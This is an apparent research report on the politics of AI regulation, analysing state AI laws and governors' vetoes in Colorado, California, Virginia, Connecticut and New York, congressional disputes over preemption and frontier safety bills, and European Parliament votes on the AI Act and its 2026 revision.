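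Republican senators Mark Baisley, Rod Pelton and Janice Rich voted against the original law but sponsored its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* reported that Baisley was satisfied that industry leaders "can live with this". A few House Republicans supported neither version. DeGraaf and Brandi Bradley opposed the 2024 bill in committee and supported the delay, but did not vote for the replacement, even though it was less strict than the law it repealed.

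The combined vote of 91 to 7 is weak evidence of how much legislators agree on AI. Few of them took part in the negotiations, and members of the working group had asked them not to change the text because they feared the deal would collapse. An AFL-CIO director told a House committee that the bill "may be the best we can do right now" and shouldn't be a model for other states. Mabrey promised to return in 2027 with a stronger bill. This resembles the "pseudo-consensus" that Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff warned about in their study of early state bills.

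The original law never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block it, the US Department of Justice joined the suit, and Weiser agreed not to enforce it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, with a start date of 1 January 2027. In October Weiser kept that date in his draft rules and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 more months after the final rules come out. Colorado businesses had made much the same request before the 2025 delay.

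### What the other governors objected to

In his September 2024 veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. An override needed 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48. Legislators didn't attempt one, and Wiener turned to SB 53.

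Virginia's HB 2094 would have imposed duties on developers and deployers much like those in Colorado's AI law. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025, arguing that its rigid framework would burden small firms and start-ups and discourage investment, and that existing laws already covered discrimination and privacy. The Senate had passed the bill 21–19, which matched the Democrats' majority in the chamber. Overriding the veto would have taken 27 Senate votes, which was out of reach.

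The Connecticut Senate passed an AI bill by Democrat James Maroney in 2024 and another in 2025, but both died after Governor Lamont threatened a veto, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. Lamont worried that broad rules would hurt businesses and hold back innovation. His economic development commissioner, O'Keefe, thought a law was "too early" for a state with 1% of the US population, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*. At least one Democratic legislator, Representative Melissa Osborne, shared these concerns in committee.

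Lamont and Maroney reached a deal in 2026 that combined Maroney's bill with the governor's proposals on children's social media use and chatbots. CT Mirror (2026) reported votes of 32–4 in the Senate and 131–17 in the House. Democrats held 25 Senate seats and 102 House seats, so at least seven of the 11 Republican senators and 29 of the 49 House Republicans supported it. The House had refused to vote on the previous year's bill.

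The deal also made the employment rules lighter. The final law requires disclosure when employers use AI but no risk assessments, and it doesn't mention "algorithmic discrimination", as Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out. Lamont praised it as "a good balance" (Office of the Governor of Connecticut, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). The law also places some duties on frontier developers (Ropes & Gray, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety*, 2026). But in July, Senate leaders called for further action in 2027, similar to a new Illinois law on severe AI risks (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law*, 2026).

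New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes the next year. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025, and legislators accepted the changes. These removed the bill's ban on releasing very risky models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also brought most of the text into line with California's SB 53, but kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Hochul said she wanted a common standard with California while the federal government failed to act.

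### Local industry or bad drafting?

Under an industrial alignment, Democrats would side with companies against legislators in their own party if they were responsible for a state's economy or had a large technology industry nearby. All four Democratic governors fit the prediction about responsibility for a state's economy. Writing early on for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Richards (2024) contrasted eager legislators with governors who were "treading cautiously".

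Holding the governor's office predicts resistance to AI regulation better than representing a place with technology companies does. Connecticut has no AI industry comparable to California's, yet Governor Lamont resisted for longer than Governor Newsom. In Colorado, the legislators Rodriguez and Mabrey both represented Denver, where the software company Palantir was based, and both wanted stronger rules than Governor Polis did. Palantir moved out of the state in 2026, and The Sum & Substance attributed the move to the state's 2024 AI law.

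Youngkin's veto can't help to test the theory. A Republican governor blocking a Democratic bill on business is what the left–right baseline predicts anyway.

Poor drafting may have been one reason the governors objected to the bills, but it was probably not the only one. Each Democrat eventually signed an AI law, which suggests that none of them opposed all regulation, but the changes went beyond clearer definitions. Newsom signed a law without SB 1047's ban on risky releases or its outside audits, Hochul removed a similar ban, and Polis and Lamont accepted laws without mandatory risk assessments.

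Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller models is especially hard to reconcile with SB 53. The objection implies that a law should cover more developers, but SB 53's main duties also apply only to large ones. Polis objected to more than how the law was drafted, since he called for a moratorium on state AI regulation while the working group was negotiating. Concern about the economy explains these choices better. That explanation may still overstate how far the governors sided with companies, because anyone with a veto can extract concessions and a final text shows only what both sides would accept.

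### Which laws lasted

| Law or bill | Who had to comply | From signing to first duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 205 | Developers and deployers in many industries | 20 months planned | Delayed, then replaced before it started |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Developers and deployers in many industries | Never signed | Vetoed |
| California SB 1047 | A few large developers | Never signed | Vetoed |
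| California SB 53 | A few large developers | 3 months | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A few large developers | 12 months | Weakened by agreement, due to start in January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers, chatbot operators, online platforms and others | 4 months | Partly in force since October 2026 |

Laws that imposed risk assessments on many deployers did worst. Every legislative district has schools, hospitals and employers that use the software these laws cover, so opponents of Colorado's law could find local allies almost anywhere. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though it covered only a few companies, which suggests that how much a law requires matters at least as much as how many companies it covers. Connecticut's law affects many employers but requires little of them beyond disclosure, and it passed easily.

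A late start date probably hurt Colorado's law as well. It gave opponents three legislative sessions to change the law before anyone had complied with it. Companies hadn't yet spent much on compliance, so few had a reason to defend the rules, and supporters couldn't point to anyone the law had helped. The EU also postponed part of its AI Act before that part had started to apply. By contrast, SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, before legislators had met again.

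However, sponsors may offer a long delay because opposition is already strong. SB 53 also had lighter duties and the governor's backing from the start, either of which could explain why it survived. The table covers six measures in five states, and only one is a repeal. Colorado's replacement law will add a little evidence in 2027, when Mabrey plans to ask legislators to strengthen it and business groups are likely to want more time.

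## Senate and House fights over AI safety and state powers

Congress could end most of these state disputes, because a federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. Since 2025, members have argued about whether the federal government should have power over frontier models, for example to test them or stop a release. They have also argued about whether federal law should prevent states from making their own rules. These questions are separate, so a member can want federal power and still want states to go further, or want to block state rules without replacing them.

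### Why Congress rarely votes on AI safety

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so a bill backed by every Republican still needed seven Democrats, and one backed by every Democrat needed 13 Republicans. Leaders rarely schedule floor time for a bill well short of 60 votes. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said in September 2026 that he saw no AI proposal close to getting a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

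Committee chairs and the House Speaker can also keep bills from coming to a vote. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past the November elections. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned AI's effect on electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

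The Senate often passes uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, which leaves no roll call and fails if any senator objects.

Other evidence is needed, and some of it is weak. Sponsoring a bill is a weak sign of support because most bills never pass, so a member risks little by doing it. An objection is a clearer sign of opposition, but only by the person who objects. Accounts of private negotiations often come from aides and lobbyists, who may want to influence the outcome.

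### The 2025 moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill, which the House passed 215–214. A budget bill was attractive because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House vote is poor evidence of members' opinions on AI because the bill also covered taxes, health care for the poor and immigration enforcement. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill, then said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

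Under Senate rules, budget bills cannot include provisions that have no real effect on federal spending or revenue, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He then made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Their version of the ban would have lasted five years and exempted some state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses.

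Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. She and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, proposed an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted it 99–1 before dawn on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep the ban.

All 47 members of the Democratic caucus and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted the same way, a party difference of two points. What senators had said beforehand shows much less agreement:

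- Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opposed the ban outright and had offered to work with Democrats to remove it.
- Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, objected that Washington should let the states experiment.
- Blackburn wanted Congress to pass its own laws on privacy and children's safety first. Until then, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".
- Cruz defended the compromise, blamed outside interests for its collapse, and then voted to remove the ban.

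The amendment to remove the ban needed only a simple majority, so it could pass with four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. Hawley, Johnson, Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine, a cosponsor, had already publicly opposed the ban. The ban's remaining supporters could not save it, and voting to keep it would only have given their opponents a campaign issue.

Later events confirm that many of the 99 had not rejected preemption itself. In March 2026 Blackburn released a draft that would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. By September Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were negotiating a bill that would do so too. The 99–1 vote is good evidence that senators would not defend a ban on state AI laws without accompanying federal rules, but little evidence of how they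 would vote on preemption combined with a federal safety law.

### From the defence bill to the FRONTIER Act

By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another way to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders considered adding preemption to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so opponents would have had to vote against military funding to stop preemption. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders left preemption out of the final text. This second defeat came without a roll-call vote on the issue.

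President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). An executive order can start lawsuits and put conditions on some federal money, but it can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt at preemption since then, arguing that no president or agency has the power to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

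The White House still needed Congress, and on 20 March 2026 it published a legislative framework that asked lawmakers to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes the approach as light-touch.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, citing the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. In June the two released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would impose duties on frontier developers and override state laws for three years. They argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a framework had to come from both parties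 to survive changes of Congress and president.

Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group also ran advertisements in Massachusetts aimed at Trahan.

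It was unclear which state laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that state frontier safety laws would survive, while *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, said all three of those laws could be overridden. The law firm's reading is more convincing, because the draft's override applied to AI development and those laws regulate developers.

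Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. The sponsors narrowed its override of state laws after seven weeks of comments, according to a press release on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional announcements.

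The change won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had doubts about the June draft but praised the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in another release on Capitol Releases. Sponsors choose which endorsements to publish, so these statements don't show how most safety groups felt. The three-year override still made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats in September, according to Roll Call.

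At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws. Any bill that doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What the Senate negotiated in 2026

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Members of Congress who already had safety proposals used the attention to ask for votes on them. The proposals differed in how much power they gave the government and who would use it.

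| Proposal | Lawmakers | Who would oversee developers | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department | Test advanced models for risks such as loss of control |
| Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Commerce secretary, with testing in dispute | Block the release of some unsafe models |
| Warner's bill | Warner (D) | New AI Safety Board | See models 45 days before release |
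| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Commerce Department | Require audits and incident reports |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Department of Homeland Security | Order a model shut down |

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their bill in 2025. It would make testing compulsory and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part. In September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reports. Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this work informally and that the bill would "put a little more process around it".

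The Senate draft had better prospects because Thune, the majority leader, was helping to write it. He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had got an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, and Cruz controlled the committee that would handle this one. The senators never published a text. The reported terms come from what aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks told Reuters (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

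The bill would have given developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also have blocked a release it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The bill would have overridden state AI laws.

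On paper this went further than SB 1047, the California bill Gavin Newsom had vetoed, which gave no agency the power to approve or stop a model in advance. Two Republican leaders were at least willing to discuss such a power, perhaps because of preemption. A Republican who dislikes regulation can still prefer one federal regulator to several Democratic states, especially while a Republican president appoints the regulator.

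For a few days the talks seemed close to success. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might appear as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

Testing was the hardest issue to negotiate. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Several Republicans wanted industry to lead, and Tillis suggested that companies first work out how to regulate themselves, after which Congress could write some of their rules into law. The negotiators also had not settled how much power the government would have to block a model's release.

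Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and she opposed overriding the states if the federal standard was weak. Her position was a further problem for the bill because it needed support from at least seven Democrats, many of whom were likely to listen to her as their senior member on the committee.

AI safety bills had no better prospects in the House. Speaker Johnson said AI companies could "self-police" and warned that a moratorium on development would end the country's lead over China. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. A bill that passed both chambers would still have needed his signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

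By mid-September, Congress had almost run out of time to act before the elections, although a few senators were still trying (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee session would have to wait until the weeks between the elections and the new Congress.

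On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his own safety bill by unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models before release. Cruz blocked the request by objecting, according to Warner's office in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

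Cruz may have supported some federal power over models despite his objection, since he was negotiating a rival bill that might have let the government block some of them. His objection also doesn't show where other Republicans stood, because once one senator objects, the rest don't need to. Warner can hardly have expected the chamber's leading Republican on AI to let a competing Democratic bill through without debate, but his request put Cruz's opposition on record five weeks before an election.

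### A House plan that leaves stronger state laws alone

After the elections, three House members proposed federal safety rules without preemption. Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require frontier developers to produce safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. It would also create an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

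Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the AI safety plan "a floor – not a ceiling" in her announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so states could keep or pass stricter laws. Maloy said the plan would leave "room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

Maloy's support deserves some weight because the White House had opposed a frontier safety bill in her state earlier in the year. She had also voted for the 2025 budget bill with the moratorium in it, which is another reason not to infer much from that House vote. But the SAFE AI Act is only an outline, which members of Congress find easier to agree on than definitions and fines, and Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts and committees for advice.

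The plan also drops preemption, which is what Obernolte's side wants most. A company that objects to following several state laws would have to follow those and a federal one. Preemption attracts Republicans and drives away Democrats, so dropping it should do the reverse. Because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, losing votes from either party makes it harder to pass.

### Where members stand on the two questions

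Members' positions on federal power over models don't predict their positions on state laws very well.

| Lawmaker | Federal power over frontier models | Federal override of state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson (R) | Against; companies can regulate themselves | For; backed the 2025 moratorium |
| Ted Cruz and John Thune (R) | For some, over catastrophic risks | For |
| Jay Obernolte (R) | For audits and incident reports | For, with a three-year limit |
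| Josh Hawley (R) | For compulsory testing | Against the 2025 moratorium |
| Celeste Maloy (R) | For | Wants states free to add safeguards |
| Lori Trahan (D) | For audits and incident reports | Accepts a three-year limit |
| Amy Klobuchar (D) | For, with government experts testing models | Negotiated a bill that included it |
| Maria Cantwell (D) | For strong standards and independent tests | Against if the federal standard is weak |
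| Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (D) | For | Against |

The table exaggerates how open Congress is to compromise, because it lists only members who have worked on AI bills, and most have not. Senate Republicans didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, even though the warnings were in the news. Among those listed, every Democrat wants federal power over models, and the Republicans' positions range from Johnson's refusal to Hawley's compulsory tests. Apart from Hawley and Maloy, these positions roughly fit the left–right baseline.

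Preemption splits both parties. Populist Republicans such as Hawley and Greene sided with most Democrats against the moratorium, partly out of hostility to large technology companies and partly to protect states' rights. This is the best evidence in Congress for a populist alignment, but it is weak. Blumenthal, Hawley's partner, is a mainstream Democrat. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in September, but so did Trahan, who supports a temporary override. Trump, the most powerful populist in the Republican Party, wants Congress to block state laws and opposes new federal restrictions.

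Democrats who are friendlier to the industry have mostly sought a national framework. Suhas Subramanyam, whose Virginia district contains one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, is founding a caucus on small AI businesses with Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, partly to start work on a federal framework. Trahan accepted preemption without giving up audits, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited her work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. That suggests Democratic leaders don't regard supporting a temporary override as disloyal, although Jeffries did not promise votes for it.

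Subramanyam's position fits the idea that lawmakers side with the industries they represent, but several others' positions don't. Cantwell represents the home state of Microsoft and Amazon, yet she has taken one of the strictest positions on testing. Obernolte, Jacobs and Ted Lieu all represent California, but Obernolte would override the state's laws, while Jacobs would let it pass stronger ones.

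There is also a hint of a civil-liberties argument over which agency should be in charge. Trahan said her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". The kill-switch bill would instead give shutdown powers to Homeland Security. Members have so far argued about this much less than about preemption, and both bills have sponsors from each party.

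### Who joins a bipartisan bill

Nearly all of these proposals began with a small group from both parties. Evidence from other subjects suggests that such groups are ordinary, so these may not be the start of a new coalition. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Pereira, Preti and colleagues, 2026) analysed who signed on to House and Senate bills in every policy area from 1973 to 2025. The data end before the current Congress.

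Earlier network studies mostly reduced cosponsorship to links between pairs of legislators. Pereira and colleagues instead treated each bill's signers as a group, since signing a bill with two other people may mean something different from signing one with 300. They scored how far each group's party mix departed from random recruitment in the chamber, with zero meaning no departure. On House bills with a Democratic sponsor, the score for excess Democrats was only 0.13 in groups of two to four members, as much as 0.84 in groups of a few dozen, and 0.48 in the largest groups. As Congress polarised, small groups kept their share of members from the other party, while middle-sized groups lost much of theirs.

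The Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills each began with two sponsors, the SAFE AI Act with three and the FRONTIER Act with six. Bipartisan support from so few members is weak evidence that AI has changed how Congress divides. A better test would be whether one of these bills still has similar numbers of sponsors from each party when it reaches 30 or 40 in total.

The study also compared ways of predicting who would join a bill next. A legislator's past cooperation with the members already on the bill predicted this better than past cooperation with its sponsor. Having worked with pairs of those members together also improved the predictions more than ties to the sponsor alone did. For example, a Republican who has often signed bills with Franklin and Trahan but never with Obernolte would be more likely to sign on to the FRONTIER Act than one who has worked only with Obernolte.

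This makes the choice of early partners important for sponsors of safety bills. Beyer joined Representative Lori Trahan in September to press House leaders for action, according to her *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Two months later he was working with Jacobs and Maloy on a plan that rejected Trahan's approach to state laws. He could bring members of one group to the other. But the pattern doesn't prove that recruiting one member brings in that member's allies. People who often sign the same bills may share a committee or opinions, and would have joined anyway.

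Bills introduced late in a two-year Congress also gain cosponsors faster but end up with fewer, and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the nineteenth month of 24. Reintroducing it early in 2027 would give its sponsors more time to recruit. More cosponsors would not guarantee votes on the floor, since earlier research cited in the study found that their number matters mainly for whether a committee considers a bill. Committee consideration would still be progress for AI safety, because the Senate talks broke down before any committee vote.

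## European Parliament votes on the AI Act and its 2026 revision

While Congress has struggled to bring AI safety bills to a vote, the European Parliament has passed a general AI law and revised it. Members voted twice on the original law and twice on the revision. The first vote each time set Parliament's position for talks with the Council, which represents the member governments, and the second was on the resulting deal.

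| Vote | Text | Yes | No | Abstain | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AI Act, negotiating position | 499 | 28 | 93 | 80% |
| March 2024 | AI Act, final deal | 523 | 46 | 49 | 85% |
| March 2026 | AI omnibus, negotiating position | 569 | 45 | 23 | 89% |
| June 2026 | AI omnibus, final deal | 423 | 57 | 174 | 65% |

All four texts passed easily. The last had the least support, mainly because more than a quarter of the members voting abstained.

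### What a "yes" meant

The 2024 law banned some uses of AI and set requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and policing. It also put duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter duties on developers of the most capable models. Those stricter duties are the nearest European equivalent of an American frontier safety bill.

The AI omnibus mainly delayed duties under the AI Act. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that both Parliament and the Council wanted the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. They wanted the rules for high-risk systems built into products to start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The omnibus also banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without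 their consent, but it left the duties on general-purpose models largely unchanged.

The AI Act imposed a set of duties, and the 2026 revision postponed some of them. A member who wanted strict rules therefore had good reason to vote yes in 2024 and no in 2026, and a member who wanted light rules had reason to do the reverse. So voting yes both times doesn't show steady support for regulation.

### How the political groups voted

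The groups changed after the June 2024 election. The nationalist Identity and Democracy group dissolved, and most of its parties, including France's National Rally and Italy's League, joined Hungary's Fidesz in a new group, Patriots for Europe. Spain's Vox also joined, from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), as did the Czech party ANO, from the liberal Renew Europe group. Alternative for Germany, which Identity and Democracy had expelled before the election, helped found a smaller group, Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN). The ECR figures for 2024 and 2026 therefore cover somewhat different parties, and the Patriots have no exact counterpart in 2024.

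The table lists the groups roughly from left to right and gives yes votes, no votes and abstentions, in that order. The 2024 and June 2026 figures come from HowTheyVote.eu. The March 2026 figures come from a count of the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026).

| Group | March 2024 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 4–21–4 (14% yes) | 9–25–3 (24%) | 8–31–2 (20%) |
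| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58–6–0 (91%) | 38–7–3 (79%) | 35–2–9 (76%) |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 129–0–1 (99%) | 101–2–3 (95%) | 114–4–11 (88%) |
| Renew Europe | 80–2–7 (90%) | 57–0–12 (83%) | 57–0–11 (84%) |
| European People's Party (EPP) | 153–1–4 (97%) | 167–0–0 (100%) | 167–0–1 (99%) |
| ECR | 38–8–13 (64%) | 74–0–0 (100%) | 13–0–62 (17%) |
| Identity and Democracy | 41–1–11 (77%) | – | – |
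| Patriots for Europe | – | 83–0–0 (100%) | 20–6–51 (26%) |
| ESN | – | 25–0–2 (93%) | 0–0–22 (0%) |
| Non-attached members | 20–7–9 (56%) | 15–11–0 (58%) | 9–14–5 (32%) |

Support in the three centre groups, the S&D, Renew and the EPP, stayed above 80% throughout. The Left opposed both laws. Members of Italy's Five Star Movement, which joined the group in 2024, cast eight of its nine yes votes in March 2026.

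Between the two final votes, ECR support fell from 64% to 17%. The drop came after March 2026, when every ECR and Patriots member who voted supported the omnibus. Most of them abstained less than 12 weeks later, after talks with the Council had changed the text. Parliament's March position would have reduced duties for many products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys, according to the Legislative Observatory, Parliament's online record of EU lawmaking. The deal of 7 May removed overlapping rules only for machinery, according to the summary in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

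The March 2026 vote fits the left–right baseline fairly well, since support rose from left to right except for dips in Renew and the ESN. In June, the centre was united in support and the groups at both ends of the spectrum were less supportive, as often happens with negotiated deals.

The June result was hard to predict from the committee votes. The two committees in charge approved Parliament's position by 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*). They then backed the final deal by 93 to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026). On the deal, 13% of committee members abstained, half the rate in the full chamber two weeks later.

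### Why the two ends held back

The right wanted more deregulation. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the ECR's negotiator, Piotr Müller of Poland, said before the June vote that the group would abstain because the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots, the ESN and Renew made similar complaints, although most Renew members voted yes. At the committee stage, the ECR had called the compromise a step in the right direction, according to the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns Europe still needs a competitiveness push*.

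In *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, Pisonero Hernàndez describes two of the ECR's amendments to the June deal. One would have specified that the law doesn't cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market. The Act already exempts most such work, so this would have clarified or widened that exemption. The other would have classified a system as high-risk only if it had a genuine safety function. Parliament never voted on either amendment because it approved the deal as a whole first.

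The Greens and The Left objected to reopening the AI Act at all and accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", though both welcomed the nudification ban. Three-quarters of the Greens voted for the deal, while three-quarters of The Left voted against it. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian who negotiated for the S&D, defended the deal as part of a European model that combines competitiveness with fundamental rights, Fakti.bg reported.

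These votes don't show a populist alignment between The Left and the Patriots. In March 2026, The Left mostly voted no while the Patriots voted yes. In June, The Left voted no because the deal weakened the law, and most Patriots abstained because they wanted it weakened further.

In June, the Patriots moved to reject the deal and lost by 468 to 135, with 51 abstentions. The Patriots and the ESN together cast only 99 votes on the deal itself, so roughly 36 of the 135 votes to reject it probably came from other groups, and some may have come from The Left. Even then, The Left and the Patriots would have agreed only on stopping the deal, because they wanted opposite things in its place.

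### The French abstentions

National totals changed more than group totals did. These are the shares of voting members from six countries who supported each final deal:

| Country | March 2024 | June 2026 | Abstentions in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 89% | 10% | 57 of 73 |
| Poland | 98% | 57% | 19 of 47 |
| Italy | 89% | 50% | 32 of 72 |
| Spain | 79% | 73% | 10 of 56 |
| Germany | 72% | 73% | 13 of 90 |
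| Czechia | 55% | 89% | 2 of 19 |

Most of the 57 French abstentions reflect political group rather than alignment with France's AI industry, which includes Mistral, one of Europe's best-known AI developers. Only 11 Renew and 11 S&D members abstained in the whole Parliament, so at least 35 of the French abstainers belonged to other groups. The National Rally has about 30 members, and they voted with their group, two-thirds of which abstained.

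The same is true of Italy and Poland. Italy's 32 abstentions match the number of Italian MEPs in the three groups furthest to the right, where the largest Italian delegation is the governing Brothers of Italy. Poland's 19 abstentions are close to the number of MEPs from Law and Justice, which sits in the ECR. Czechia is more surprising. Its largest delegation, ANO, belongs to the Patriots, but 17 Czech MEPs voted yes, so at least a few Czech Patriots must have voted differently from most of their group.

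The French members of Renew and the S&D broke with their groups. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, reports that both delegations largely abstained in June and that some Socialists voted against the deal. The split had already begun in March, when members elected in France made up 11 of Renew's 12 abstainers. Valérie Hayer, the group's French leader, voted yes. Three French Socialists, Christophe Clergeau, Murielle Laurent and Chloé Ridel, also voted yes in March but then had the minutes record that they had meant to abstain.

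Although the French delegations in two rival groups, Renew and the Socialists, both abstained, other evidence points against a shared aim of protecting French industry. The omnibus postponed costs for companies, so a member protecting French developers had reason to support it. French members of the EPP did support it, since their group had one abstention and no votes against. Renew's main complaint was that the omnibus simplified too little, while Socialists more often worry that such laws remove too many protections, so the two delegations may have abstained for opposite reasons.

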